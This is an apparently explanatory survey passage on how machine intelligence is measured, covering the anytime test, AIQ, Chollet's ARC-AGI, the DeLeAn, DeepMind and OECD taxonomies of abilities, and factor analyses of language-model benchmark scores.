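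One could look for a "natural" reference machine, for example by accepting only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short translator. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. No sensible tester would use a machine that favours the punishing environments, which are contrived. But the three-environment case needs nothing contrived, so close rankings remain doubtful even when testers choose reasonable machines. Testers can still use Υ if they name the machine, but it then defines a separate scale for each machine, not a single scale of intelligence.

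### An adaptive test for any system

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also criticized the weights. The 16 or so environments with a complexity of at most 4 bits would carry about 95% of the total weight, so a brilliant system that was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. Many simple environments, such as one that always gives the same reward, can't distinguish between agents. A complex environment isn't necessarily difficult, because its complicated rules might apply only after one long, specific sequence of actions that most agents would never try.

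Their alternative, the anytime test, uses only environments in which the agent can always affect its future rewards. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and each environment is balanced so that random behaviour earns 0 on average. The test replaces *K* with a version of *Kt* that includes the environment's slowest response. This keeps the calculation finite and excludes environments that would make the agent wait.

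The test adapts to the agent in the following steps.

1. It starts at complexity 1 and allows one microsecond.
2. It selects an unused environment at roughly the current complexity and records the agent's average reward *R* when the time runs out.
3. It multiplies the complexity by 1 + *R*/2, so success leads to harder environments and failure to easier ones.
4. It increases the time allowed by half and returns to step 2.

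The score is the average of all the rewards so far, and the tester can stop whenever time runs out. An agent at complexity 8 that earns a reward of 0.5 moves up to 10, and a reward of −0.5 then moves it down to 7.5. Starting with a time limit of one microsecond allows for very fast programs and wastes little time on slow ones. After 34 rounds, the limit is almost one second, and the whole test has taken less than two.

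A strong agent faces harder environments than a weak one, but a plain average does not usually penalize it for this, because an agent can reach harder environments only by earning more than it loses. If two agents complete the same number of environments, the one that reaches a much higher complexity will usually have the higher average. Averaging also discourages an agent from failing on purpose to return to easy environments, since those failures count against it.

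The design solves the problem of running the test, but it still requires a choice of reference machine as an input. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect this choice to matter less as the test gets longer. Their paper uses hypothetical values to illustrate the expected results for random, human and superintelligent test-takers, so it gives no evidence that the test would rank real systems in the right order.

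### Estimating the score by running random programs

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) stayed closer to the original formula. Its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is the average reward an agent earns in a sample of randomly generated environments. A computer writes each environment's program by choosing random bits until the program is complete. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often and a simple average already includes the formula's weights.

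The test uses BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols, as its reference machine because valid programs are easy to generate in it. It adds an instruction for random behaviour and allows each program 1,000 steps of computation per turn. About 90% of the programs finished within that limit, and the test discards the rest. Rewards run from −100 to 100.

One bit in each program determines whether its rewards change sign. Legg and Veness run every program both ways, which gives a random agent an AIQ of zero and makes the estimates more precise. When comparing two agents, they test both on the same sample of programs, so that neither gets an easier set by luck.

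The AIQ thus has a zero that doesn't depend on human performance. But an agent can score below zero, and doing so reliably requires some knowledge of the environment, just as getting every answer wrong on a true-or-false test requires knowing the answers. Zero therefore marks random behaviour, not an absence of intelligence, and an AIQ of 40 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of an AIQ of 20.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of language affects the results. A reference machine similar to Lisp would favour agents that are good with lists, and one similar to Prolog would favour agents that are good with logical rules. They expect the effect to be significant but not large enough to make the test useless. To test skills that matter in the real world, they suggest a reference machine that resembles the world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. That would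 probably make the scores more relevant, but the designer would then be choosing the content of the test, as the designer of a benchmark does.

### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing Humans and AI Agents* (2011), Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested whether such a scale could rank people and programs believably. They gave a simplified version of the anytime test to a small group of people and to Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates from experience how much reward each action will bring in each situation. Both had to move between connected cells in which one object left positive rewards and another left negative ones. The people used a graphical interface that didn't explain the rules.

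Q-learning scored about as well as the people. The program could do almost nothing else that they could, such as reading or planning a journey, so the test was not a plausible measure of general intelligence. Its small environments gave people little chance to use what they knew about objects, language or other people. Test-takers also had to work out what the task was before solving it, so the score combined the difficulty of both steps. The trial showed that one computational test can produce scores for both people and software, but that a shared numerical scale doesn't make the comparison meaningful.

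### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a different quantity in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, one after a thousand practice games and the other after ten million. A test of chess skill gives them the same score, but under Chollet's definition the first is more intelligent if both began with the same knowledge.

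He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Simplified, the formula is the average over a set of tasks of

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the information about the task that the system contains before training, and experience is the information it gets during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when a solution that works perfectly in the training situations is little help in the test situations. All three are program lengths or ratios of them, so Chollet's formula, like Υ, cannot be computed exactly and needs a reference machine. The tester must also choose and weight the tasks. Chollet accepts this because he thinks intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks.

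His practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, tries to control these quantities without calculating them. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The puzzles should require only priors that people have from early childhood, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, which limits the value of practising on others.

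Language models did poorly on these puzzles for several years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only about 5% of them in 2024. In December of that year, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that OpenAI's o3 had solved 75.7% of a set of unpublished puzzles, and 87.5% with roughly 170 times as much computation. ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and the leading models at the time scored below 10% on it. Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on it.

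Those percentages measure skill at ARC puzzles, so they don't directly give the efficiency in Chollet's formula. OpenAI had trained o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and nobody knows how to measure the relevant priors in a model trained on a large part of the internet. ARC Prize therefore publishes the cost per puzzle next to the score. Cost is a useful measure of efficiency, but it reflects the computation a system uses to answer, whereas Chollet's formula counts the information the system needed in order to learn.

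ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, comes closer to the definition. It consists of small games without instructions, so a system has to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. The number of actions directly measures experience within the game, but it leaves out whatever the system learned beforehand. The comparison with people also requires a human sample again, which the computational approach was meant to make unnecessary.

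## Choosing which abilities to measure

Formal definitions of difficulty exist for only a few abilities, such as induction and deduction. Researchers who want to cover everything from language to self-knowledge therefore start with a list of abilities based on their own judgement. A system's profile can show strengths and weaknesses only in the listed abilities, so if planning is missing, a system that plans badly may look the same as one that plans well. If the list splits one ability into two, the same weakness counts twice.

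### Merging existing lists

In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021) wanted to find out which jobs AI research was most likely to affect. They had 59 work tasks, such as calculating budgets, and 328 AI benchmarks, but the two hardly matched. For example, no ordinary work task requires playing Go, but a program needs memory and planning to play it well, and many jobs require those abilities too. So they connected the tasks and benchmarks through the abilities that both require.

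José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold introduced the list of abilities in 2019. It merges six others: Thurstone's primary mental abilities, the broad abilities of CHC theory, the contents page of a book on animal cognition, the main subject areas of a leading AI journal, and two lists that AI researchers had proposed for testing general intelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Vold matched synonyms and aimed for categories roughly as broad as CHC's broad abilities. They left out narrow skills such as driving. They also left out general intelligence, because it would influence everything else on the list.

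That left 14 abilities:

- memory processes
- sensorimotor interaction
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- attention and search
- planning, sequential decision-making and acting
- comprehension and expression
- communication
- emotion and self-control
- navigation
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning
- mind modelling (working out what others believe and want) and social interaction
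- metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and confidence assessment

The compilers treated two abilities as separate if a system, natural or artificial, could master one while failing at the other. Six people then marked which abilities each work task inherently requires, and an ability counted as required if at least two of them chose it. For calculating budgets, all six chose quantitative and logical reasoning, and no other ability got more than one vote. For resolving conflicts, seven abilities counted as required.

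The DeLeAn catalogue (short for "demand-level annotation") grew out of this list. For *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) needed scales for rating how much of each ability a question demands of a language model. They adapted seven of the 14 abilities and split some of them, for a total of 11 "elemental" abilities. The descriptions below condense those on the project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence).

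| Elemental ability | What the task requires |
|---|---|
| Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a body of information |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and stories |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Building new concepts and drawing analogies |
| Identifying relevant information | Recognising what helps to solve the task |
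| Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| Mind modelling and social cognition | Reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules to premises |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Predicting how objects relate and interact in space |

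Five more scales cover knowledge: applied sciences, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life. Another two measure "extraneous" demands, which make a question harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before, for instance in a textbook. It matters because a system may have memorized the answer to a familiar question. Volume rises with the time a competent person would need to answer. If a system gets a simple addition right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get ten such additions all right only about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A question that requires all ten is therefore much harder than a single addition, though it needs no more quantitative reasoning.

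These are the 18 scales. Unguessability is a separate measure, the percentage chance of getting a question wrong by guessing. For a random guess among four options, it is 75%.

Zhou and colleagues set four criteria for the catalogue:

1. Each ability must be general enough to help describe a wide range of human activities.
2. People and language models must be able to understand it, so that plain language can define its levels.
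3. The catalogue makes no assumption about which abilities go together in people or in language models.
4. Two abilities are distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a high level of one but not the other.

The restriction to text explains why the catalogue has no scales for hearing or movement. It doesn't obviously explain why planning and memory lack their own scales, since people can pose a planning problem in writing. An evaluator would have to look for signs of poor planning in the other scores.

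### Starting from human cognition

Google DeepMind's taxonomy starts from research on people because it is meant to track progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match the full range of human cognitive abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) draws on theories of cognition, experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models, and identifies eight basic faculties and two composite ones.

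| Faculty | What the system does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Takes in and processes information | Judging depth, reading |
| Generation | Produces outputs | Speech, code, movement |
| Attention | Focuses on what matters | Ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquires knowledge and skills | Learning by watching others |
| Memory | Stores and retrieves information | Recalling facts and events |
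| Reasoning | Draws valid conclusions | Deduction, induction, analogy |
| Metacognition | Monitors and controls its own thinking | Noticing its own errors |
| Executive functions | Directs behaviour towards goals | Planning, resisting habits |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finds solutions within a domain | Mathematics, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition (composite) | Interprets social situations and responds | Cooperation, negotiation |

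Each composite faculty draws on several basic ones. To solve a problem, a system may have to perceive it, recall relevant facts, break it into parts and plan the steps. A low score for problem solving therefore doesn't identify the cause, but the scores for the basic faculties might.

Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind define the faculties by what a system accomplishes, not how. A test of memory should measure how well a system keeps track of information over time, whether or not it has separate short-term and long-term stores as the brain does. Engineers who list a system's modules take the opposite approach. Burnell and colleagues don't always follow their own principle, however. They write that automatic pattern matching would not typically count as reasoning, which is a condition on how a system reaches its conclusions. If two systems gave identical answers on a test, one by inference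 and the other by matching patterns, only the first would typically count as reasoning.

Much of the taxonomy had no good tests when Burnell and Kelly announced it in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (2026). They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025 to help policymakers compare AI with the abilities that people use at work. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, each of the nine indicators has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieval in Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Where no suitable test existed,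 experts judged AI's level.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates AI, as of November 2024, at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates AI at level 2 in social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation (handling objects); and robotic intelligence.

The experts used the lower levels for steps that AI had already taken and the upper ones for steps that remained, so ratings near the middle are partly a product of the design. They don't show that AI was about halfway to human ability in everything. The nine ratings also don't all describe the same system. The level for creativity reflects systems such as AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in board games, while language models were typically at level 2.

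Each scale also combines several abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both got level 2 on social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong memory for social information but no body, while AIBO had a body and basic perception but much weaker problem-solving skills. The scales also overlap. Hallucination, the tendency of language models to present invented information as fact, disappears at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but the critical evaluation of knowledge appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. Until it does, level 3 on one scale may be much harder to reach than level 3 on another.

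The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) uses the nine indicators to compare AI with the requirements of different occupations, and finds that AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of occupations that involve routine information processing and administration. The ratings from November 2024 predate the AI agents released in 2025 and all but the earliest reasoning models, so they are now mainly a historical record.

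### When two abilities count as one

The lists differ most in how they decide that two abilities are distinct.

| List | Drawn from | Members and grain | Rule for separating two abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHC theory | Human test scores | 17 broad abilities, more than 70 narrow ones | People's scores on them vary separately |
| Tolan and colleagues | Six lists from psychology, animal cognition and AI | 14 broad abilities | A system could conceivably master one and fail at the other |
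| DeLeAn | Tolan and colleagues' list, with additions | 11 elemental abilities, 5 areas of knowledge, 2 extraneous demands, plus unguessability | Many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one but not the other |
| DeepMind | Research on human cognition | 8 basic and 2 composite faculties, with many sub-abilities | No single rule; evidence that they can fail separately |
| OECD | Human psychology and skills used at work | 9 domains, each covering several abilities | Expert judgement, with some overlap |

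The rules can give different answers about whether to separate metacognition from logical reasoning. To apply the CHC rule, researchers might give a large group of people two logic tests and two metacognition tests, such as judging which of their own answers are correct. Suppose the two logic tests correlate at 0.6, and so do the two metacognition tests. If every logic test also correlates at 0.6 with every metacognition test, Spearman's check holds because both products are 0.36. One factor is then enough, and the scores give no reason to separate the two abilities. If the correlations between logic and metacognition tests are only 0.3, the products are 0.36 and 0.09. One factor can't produce that pattern, so the researchers would separate the abilities.

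DeLeAn's rule can be applied without test results. A long deduction from stated premises by a stated procedure needs a lot of logic but little awareness of what one knows. Good judgement about one's own knowledge matters much more than logic in a quiz on obscure facts that penalises wrong answers. Since many tasks of both kinds are conceivable, the rule treats the two abilities as distinct. Zhou and colleagues use this pair as an example and say that how strongly the two abilities correlate in people or AI systems makes no difference. If the correlations were all 0.6, the CHC rule would therefore give one ability and DeLeAn's rule would give two.

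The CHC rule rests on evidence, but that evidence is about a particular population. Zhou and colleagues point out that reasoning scales may have done little to distinguish models through 2024, when most models didn't work through a problem step by step before answering. The scales became more informative in 2025, after developers had trained models to reason. A list that kept only the abilities that separated earlier models might have left out reasoning. The rule also misses any ability that nobody tests. The version of CHC theory that Tolan and colleagues reproduce has ten broad abilities, including two for speed but none for metacognition, possibly only because the test batteries behind the theory didn't measure it.

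DeLeAn's rule is stable but allows too many abilities. Many conceivable tasks require adding even numbers but not odd ones, yet nobody wants a separate scale for each kind of addition. Only the criterion of generality excludes such narrow abilities, and it has no fixed threshold. Zhou and colleagues chose their subdivisions after several rounds of discussion, so another group could apply the same criteria and get 12 or 30 scales.

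It is also unclear whether the separation has to work in both directions. Of the seven work tasks whose ratings Tolan and colleagues print as examples, three require both comprehension and communication, one requires comprehension without communication, and none requires communication without comprehension. If this held for every task, communication would be a special use of comprehension and expression, not an independent ability, but a rule that required separation in only one direction would still count it as distinct.

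Tasks that separate two abilities may be rare in practice, even when they are conceivable. In the questions that Zhou and colleagues rated, the demand for abstraction correlated at more than 0.8 with the demands for metacognition and for logical reasoning. An evaluator using those questions would struggle to tell which of these abilities a failing system lacked.

Burnell and colleagues distinguish abilities partly by using observed cases where one failed and the other didn't. They separate low-level perception, such as detecting edges, from high-level perception, such as recognising objects, because studies of people show that the two can fail independently, though they call the dividing line fuzzy. They make a similar argument for learning and memory. A system that recalls stored facts but can't update them has a learning problem, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has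 a memory problem. Observing one ability fail without the other is stronger evidence that they are distinct than merely imagining it, but a separation caused by the structure of the human brain might not exist in software.

DeLeAn's rule is the most practical for drafting a list, because the list doesn't have to change with each new model. But the rule establishes only that two scales are defined differently. Real systems might still do equally well or badly on both, and only their test results can show whether they do.

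### Abilities that people lack

A list based on human abilities may leave out abilities that only machines have and include some that don't matter for machines. This objection is strongest against lists taken directly from human testing, such as the one used in a proposed AGI score based on CHC theory.

Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to AI, and they mention lidar (sensing distance with laser light) and the direct generation of images as abilities that AI systems have and people don't. They describe their taxonomy as a starting point and expect later versions to cover such abilities. The taxonomy already includes one such ability, text perception, because language models take in text directly, whereas people have to see, hear or touch it.

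The best defence of the ten faculties is that they suit the question of whether AI matches human generality, where a serious weakness in something most people can do matters even if the machine has other strengths. This defence doesn't work for someone who wants to know everything a system can do, because a dangerous or useful ability could fall outside all ten.

Zhou and colleagues reply that their catalogue doesn't copy the human hierarchy or assume that people and machines share a structure of abilities. They also expect to add scales as AI changes. But their second criterion requires every new ability to be one that people can understand. If a system had an ability that people had no concept for, the catalogue couldn't include it, and the evaluator would see only successes that the existing scales didn't explain.

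The OECD regards the human reference point as an advantage because human abilities change slowly while AI changes fast. It distinguishes doing a human task faster or more accurately from doing something no human can do, and leaves the second for possible future extensions. This keeps the scales stable but omits the abilities the objection is about.

### What the lists leave out

The version of CHC theory that Tolan and colleagues reproduce includes two broad abilities for speed, but they dropped speed because they decided it wasn't a proper ability. Burnell and colleagues consider it partly cognitive, since a better strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. They recommend measuring it alongside every faculty, because a self-driving car that recognises a hazard too late is of little use. DeLeAn's volume scale uses the time a person would need, not the time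 the system takes.

Only the OECD gives creativity its own scale. Tolan and colleagues considered it too general, like intelligence itself. Burnell and colleagues doubt that it can be measured objectively, because judgements of quality are subjective. They cover it indirectly through flexibility, knowledge and problem solving. The OECD also drafted an indicator for consciousness but left it out of the 2025 release.

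None of the four AI lists has a scale for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do. Tolan and colleagues excluded personality because developers can simulate it by changing a machine's goals. Burnell and colleagues think propensities such as willingness to take risks are essential for judging safety but need separate tests. Zhou and colleagues invite others to add propensities to the catalogue. The omission affects how to read some scores. For example, DeepMind's taxonomy includes deception as a social skill, so a high score for it would mean that a system can deceive people, not that it tends to.

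The frameworks differ most in how they treat physical action. The OECD has separate indicators for manipulation and robotic intelligence, and Tolan and colleagues include sensorimotor interaction and navigation. DeLeAn covers reasoning about physical objects but not moving them. DeepMind puts motor control under generation, along with writing, speech and computer use. Depending on how evaluators combine the tests, a robot that grasps objects well but speaks badly could get the same generation score as a fluent chatbot.

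## Finding factors in the scores of many models

Researchers can study which abilities vary separately in real systems by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests, and applying the methods Spearman and Thurstone developed for people's scores. Since 2023, most such studies have found one large general factor. Researchers disagree about what it represents, because AI models' scores can rise together for reasons that have no close parallel in people.

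### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Some benchmarks are harder or spread the models out more than others, so analysts standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Every column then has a variance of 1, so the total variance equals the number of benchmarks. Analysts then calculate the correlation between each pair of columns.

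In principal component analysis, they find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that varies most from model to model. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. If test *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and its correlation with test *j* is *r<sub>ij</sub>*, the variance of the weighted sum is

variance = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *w<sub>j</sub>* *r<sub>ij</sub>*

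where the sum covers every combination of *i* and *j*, including each test with itself.

Take three tests, with each pair correlated at 0.7. The tests are interchangeable, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the product of any two weights is 1/3. The correlation table has nine entries: three 1s, for each test with itself, and six 0.7s. The variance is therefore

(3 × 1 + 6 × 0.7) / 3 = 2.4

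The first eigenvalue of the correlation table is 2.4. The total variance is 3, so the first component accounts for 2.4/3, or 80%, and the other two account for 10% each.

Factor analysis adds an assumption about where the scores come from. Each standardised score *z<sub>i</sub>* has a part that depends on a common factor *g* and a part *e<sub>i</sub>* that is specific to the test and includes measurement error:

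*z<sub>i</sub>* = *a<sub>i</sub>* *g* + *e<sub>i</sub>*

By Spearman's rule, the product of two loadings must be 0.7, so each loading is about 0.84. The factor then accounts for 0.84², or 70%, of the variance in each test. The first component's share is higher, at 80%, because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test. Some researchers report a factor's share of only the common variance, which excludes this specific variance, and that share is 100% here. Published percentages are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

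Analysts also have to decide how many factors to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, which means the component accounts for more variance than a single test does. Horn's parallel analysis is usually stricter. The analyst generates many random tables of the same size and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is higher than the matching eigenvalue in about 95% of them. Small samples produce strong correlations by chance, so a factor needs a larger eigenvalue to pass.

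### One large factor

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) published the first study of this kind on language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found a mean correlation of 0.56. Three moderately correlated factors explained 82% of the variance, and they named these comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word of a text) and reasoning.

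The factor model fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues blamed the small sample and found similar factors with a second statistical method. But their table of factor scores shows that the reasoning factor also depends heavily on two closely related OpenAI models, which scored 3.58 and 3.11. No other model scored above 1.04, and those two account for more than three quarters of the factor's variance. The factor mostly reflects whatever those two models did unusually well, which may explain why it includes tests of social bias, truthfulness and toxic comments as well as mathematics.

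David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in 2024. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that they began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. They tried to sort the tests into four CHC abilities, including fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor, which explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge.

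The general factor may not be intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found little evidence of fluid intelligence and preferred to call the factor achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill. In their title, they pose the choice between intelligence and achievement as a question.

Later studies cover newer models and other kinds of test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyses standard benchmarks before introducing its own tests. *AGC-Bench* (2026) applies factor analysis to creativity. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a leaderboard from July 2026 that includes tests of paid professional work, and counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration.

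| Study | Sample | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 tasks | Three factors, with 82% of the variance between them |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 tests | General factor with about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | One factor with 75%; all loadings above 0.76 |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 areas of creativity | One factor with 81.5% |
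| Kearns | 4,395 models | 19 reasoning and language tasks | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the common variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations with complete scores | 12 benchmarks | First component with 79.4% |

Studies agree less on the number of factors than on the size of the largest one. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but parallel analysis allows up to three. Zhu cites a 60-model study that used looser rules and kept eight factors.

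Thurstone's objection that every battery of tests has its own general factor applies here too. *AGC-Bench* controlled for each model's score on a test of letter-string analogies and still found a creativity factor, so it concluded that the factor was not just fluid reasoning. But one analogy test is an imperfect measure of general capability, so the creativity factor could still be largely the same factor that other studies find in mathematics and coding.

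Haznitrama and colleagues found a test that may not measure the usual factor. They gave ten models a visual puzzle test based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard measure of fluid reasoning in people. The models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that benchmarks may correlate so strongly partly because developers keep choosing similar ones.

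### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers adopt new methods. He compiled a table of scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the cells were empty. To compare results over time, he therefore used four benchmarks with better coverage, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and programming.

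| Release period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that laboratories at first all relied on larger models and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far they had progressed. The laboratories then began to specialise. The last period includes reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1.

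The final figure of 64% comes from only four models, too few to show a trend. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still account for roughly 60% of the variance on average, because so few points nearly always line up to some extent. The 64% therefore can't show that a second factor has appeared, or even that a general factor remains. Krakauer accepts that no significance test is possible for this period and calls the second factor suggestive.

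The earlier fall has better support. With a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, the share drops from 92% to 77% between the second and third periods, each of which has seven models. Parallel analysis finds one factor in both periods but doesn't test whether the drop is real. A ceiling effect could also contribute. Once most models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, the remaining differences are largely noise, so its correlations with other benchmarks fall even if the underlying abilities haven't diverged.

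Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation comes from removing the first component and correlating what is left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, and the mean is −0.24, which he interprets as a set of trade-offs between abilities. But the method almost guarantees this result. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The differences for each model must then add up to zero, which forces a mean correlation of about −0.25 if they are equally variable across benchmarks.

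Individual pairs are more informative than this mean. Competition mathematics and graduate science remain positively correlated after the subtraction, as do school mathematics and programming, but the correlation between competition mathematics and graduate science falls from 0.92 to 0.13 between the second and third periods. Zhu's later sample, which includes many reasoning models, still has only one factor by parallel analysis, so the general factor remained dominant after these models arrived.

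### A common factor without a common ability

In the example with three tests, the factor with loadings of 0.84 could equally be a reasoning ability or the models' release date. If each test correlates with release date at 0.84 and the tests have nothing else in common, their correlations with one another are again 0.7.

Release date is a serious candidate because developers design new models to beat old ones at everything. In Krakauer's data, it accounts for between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five main benchmarks. To adjust for it, analysts fit a line through each benchmark's scores over time and analyse how far each model lies above or below that line. Suppose release date had a correlation of 0.6 with each of the three tests. The correlation left between two tests would be

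(0.7 − 0.6²) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.53

and the first component's share would fall from 80% to 69%. In Krakauer's data for 19 models, the same kind of adjustment lowers the share from 90% to 77%.

Zhu found that release date explained about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When the analysis included only one configuration per underlying model, the drop was 24.1 points.

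Model size can also make scores on different tasks correlate. Larger models generally do better on all kinds of tasks, and all three of Burnell and colleagues' factors correlated with the logarithm of model size, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.70. Krakauer points out that models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so scores may correlate because of shared material rather than a shared mechanism. Laboratories also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals watch, and a laboratory with enough money to train for all of them can raise those scores together, even if the skills involved are largely unrelated.

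Thomson's sampling theory, that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping skills, could also apply to models. Suppose a model's competence consists of thousands of small, independent skills, such as knowing a fact or a step in a calculation, and each test draws on a random 70% of them. Any two tests will then share about 70% of the skills they use, and their correlation will be about 0.7. This gives the same correlation table as before, with a first eigenvalue of 2.4, although no skill is general. The factor would still help predict scores, because a model with more of the skills will tend to do better on every test. But it would only summarize those skills, and nobody could improve it directly.

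The sample can also create a factor. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and warned that many are modified versions or mergers of a few base models. If a sample contained a hundred variants of a weak model and a hundred of a strong one, all the benchmarks on which the strong model leads would correlate positively with each other, but the sample would contain little more information than two models would. Hardy and colleagues also found that information about who submitted a model accounted for about 9% of the variance in scores, more than the model's architecture did.

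Some of these explanations are compatible with a general ability. Size and later training methods may produce a real ability that helps with many tasks. If so, adjusting for them also removes part of that ability. Zhu makes this point about release date. The correlations alone can't distinguish between a general ability that size produces and many separate skills that grow with size. Experiments could provide better evidence, for example by training a model on one kind of task and checking which other scores change.

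### Separating size from ability

Kearns argues that earlier factor studies mistook model size for an ability, and tries to separate the two with a "structured capabilities model". In it, size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores:

ability<sub>*k*</sub> = *w<sub>k</sub>* × log(size) + *u<sub>k</sub>*

score<sub>*i*</sub> = *L<sub>i1</sub>* × ability<sub>1</sub> + *L<sub>i2</sub>* × ability<sub>2</sub> + … + *e<sub>i</sub>*

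Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is the effect of size on ability *k*, and *u<sub>k</sub>* lets two models of the same size differ in that ability. The loading *L<sub>ik</sub>* is how much task *i* depends on ability *k*. The error *e<sub>i</sub>* covers peculiarities of the task, such as confusing instructions. Kearns first transforms the scores to allow for guessing and for the S-shaped curve that accuracy tends to follow as models grow.

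Kearns fitted the structured model to the scores of 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that ranges from logic puzzles to recognising sarcasm. In a plain factor analysis of the untransformed scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and language model size explained 47% of the variation in that factor. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

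Kearns's own comparison undermines this conclusion. When he transformed the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the structured model. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed little. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation raised the first factor's share to 91.8%, so transforming the scores doesn't always break up a dominant factor. Kearns's factors can also correlate with one another, and a general ability could cause those correlations.

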